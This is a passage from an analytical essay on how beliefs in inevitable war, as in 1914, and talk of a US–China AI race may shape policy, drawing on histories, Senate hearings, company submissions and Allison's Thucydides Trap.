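The belief that a later war was likely did make waiting less attractive. Suppose a government values continued peace at 0.5, victory at 1 and defeat at 0, and that fighting reduces the value of either outcome by 0.3. It has a 50% chance of winning now but only a 30% chance later. War now is worth 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, while a later war would be worth nothing. If the chance of a later war is *w*, waiting is worth 0.5(1 − *w*). A government that puts *w* at 40% should wait, because waiting is worth 0.3. If it puts *w* at 80%, it should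 fight now even though the military balance is the same, because waiting is worth only 0.1.

Historians disagree about how widespread such fatalism was. Wolfgang Mommsen argued in a 1981 essay that the idea of inevitable war had spread through German public life in the decade before 1914 and had become partly self-fulfilling. Holger Afflerbach has argued that many Europeans thought a great war improbable, and that leaders took risks in July 1914 partly because earlier crises had ended peacefully. Both may be right, since generals often expected war while many civilians did not. That combination may have been particularly dangerous, because soldiers who wanted to fight before it was too late were advising politicians who thought they could still take risks without starting a great war.

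Nye, who denies that the First World War was inevitable, has warned that believing a war is inevitable can help cause it. The German case supports him, but we can't tell from it how much the belief contributed by itself, because Moltke was also responding to a real change. Russia's new railways and larger army were about to ruin his war plan. Without that change, his fatalism might not have contributed to war.

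### Who promotes the AI race?

In debates about AI, talk of a race is more common than talk of a trap. In his essay *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea of a race for decisive advantage a fiction, and fears that it could become self-fulfilling. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar argument. On this view, a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, but the stronger forms of the race story come almost entirely from the West, and the actual race to AGI is mostly among American companies.

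*When the Chips Are Down*, a paper completed in April 2026 by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, is about technology companies and investors as "power brokers" in the supposed race. One co-author used the research for the article in Transformer, which reports that Silicon Valley's leading figures promote the race in newspaper advertisements, industry white papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen, for example, argued against AI safety regulation by writing that the greatest risk was that "China wins global dominance".

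Two other papers offer similar evidence. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses linked the unrestricted development of AI to the defence of American values, and several senators then took up the idea. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) looks at what AI companies told the US government when it asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all appealed to competition with China or other authoritarian states, and Google wrote that "policy decisions will determine the outcome". According to the study, this framing risks turning policy choices with several reasonable answers into yes-or-no questions of national survival.

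The language has since spread well beyond the companies. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission's 2024 recommendation for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. They don't think China is committed to racing to superintelligence yet, and they warn the United States against provoking it into doing so. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites the Bank of China's plan to invest 1 trillion yuan and a report that Beijing had told its AI leaders to avoid travel to the United States. These moves could be reactions to American talk of a race, but chip controls or China's own ambitions would explain them equally well.

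This evidence shows that companies promote the race and often benefit from it, but it is much weaker evidence that they persuaded the government. Witnesses usually give their statements before senators question them, so one would expect them to introduce many of the ideas. The first major controls on AI chips, in October 2022, also came before ChatGPT and these hearings. But Eric Schmidt's commission had already been warning Washington about Chinese AI, so the industry's influence may have started earlier. Officials may also have reached the same view on their own. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes an account of private conversations with Biden's senior officials, every one of which "came back to China".

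A financial interest doesn't make a warning false. From 1906 H. H. Mulliner, who ran the Coventry Ordnance Works, told the British government that the German arms maker Krupp was greatly expanding its capacity. His company stood to profit from a larger navy, and his warnings contributed to the scare of 1909. Krupp had expanded, but by 1912 Germany had far fewer dreadnoughts than the alarmists had predicted. The government needed to take Mulliner's warning seriously without relying on his word for what the Germans would do with their new capacity.

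Talk of a trap could plausibly make conflict more likely, but the size of any effect is unknown. Transcripts and company submissions cannot show what effect such language has, and the exchange between Chan and Zarakol rests on argument and historical examples. Researchers could test the effect more directly by giving randomly assigned groups the same facts about Chinese AI, described as a race, a Thucydides Trap or a shared safety problem, and then comparing the groups' support for chip controls, arms spending or an agreement with China. Even a good experiment on the public, though, would not show how a president reacts after years of intelligence briefings.

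### Allison's reply and the cost of silence

Allison can answer that a warning is supposed to change behaviour. *What Is the Thucydides Trap?* (Kennedy, 2026) quotes Allison's view that avoiding war has required "huge, painful adjustments in attitudes and actions" from both sides. Leaders are unlikely to make such adjustments if they think nothing is wrong. A commentary republished by Nghiên cứu Biển Đông (2015), a Vietnamese site about the South China Sea, criticised Xi and Obama on these grounds, arguing that in dismissing the trap they missed the part of Thucydides' account that could most help them avoid a conflict.

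Chan concedes that a vivid analogy can move people to prevent a disaster. But he argues that a misapplied one can also lead to bad policy, and that Allison's sensational presentation overshadows the cautions he gives.

Playing down a real rivalry can also be dangerous. In 1914 Grey's mixed signals left German leaders hoping that Britain would stay out. Ja Ian Chong, another contributor to the roundtable, reports that Chan wants the United States to reduce its support for Taiwan and accept Chinese claims in the South and East China Seas, because Chan thinks Beijing is unlikely to attack unless provoked. If Chan is wrong, Taiwan would suffer the consequences.

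Scepticism about AI may make a preventive war less likely, but Rendall and colleagues think it may also lead policymakers to underestimate the danger of losing control of a superintelligence. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports a similar concern from analysts, who fear that the competition could drive humanity "off a cliff". These analysts use alarming language to argue for cooperation, so alarm need not lead to confrontation.

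The advice that comes with the warning matters more. Regular contact between the two armed forces, which Xi requested in September, would be useful whether or not a power transition is under way. A government that fears the trap has good reason to agree to such contact, but one that believes it is in a race may think safety rules would help its rival. Allison's 2019 essay on AI encouraged both the fear of a trap and the belief in a race, and readers who mainly remembered the race would have concluded that the United States should speed up.
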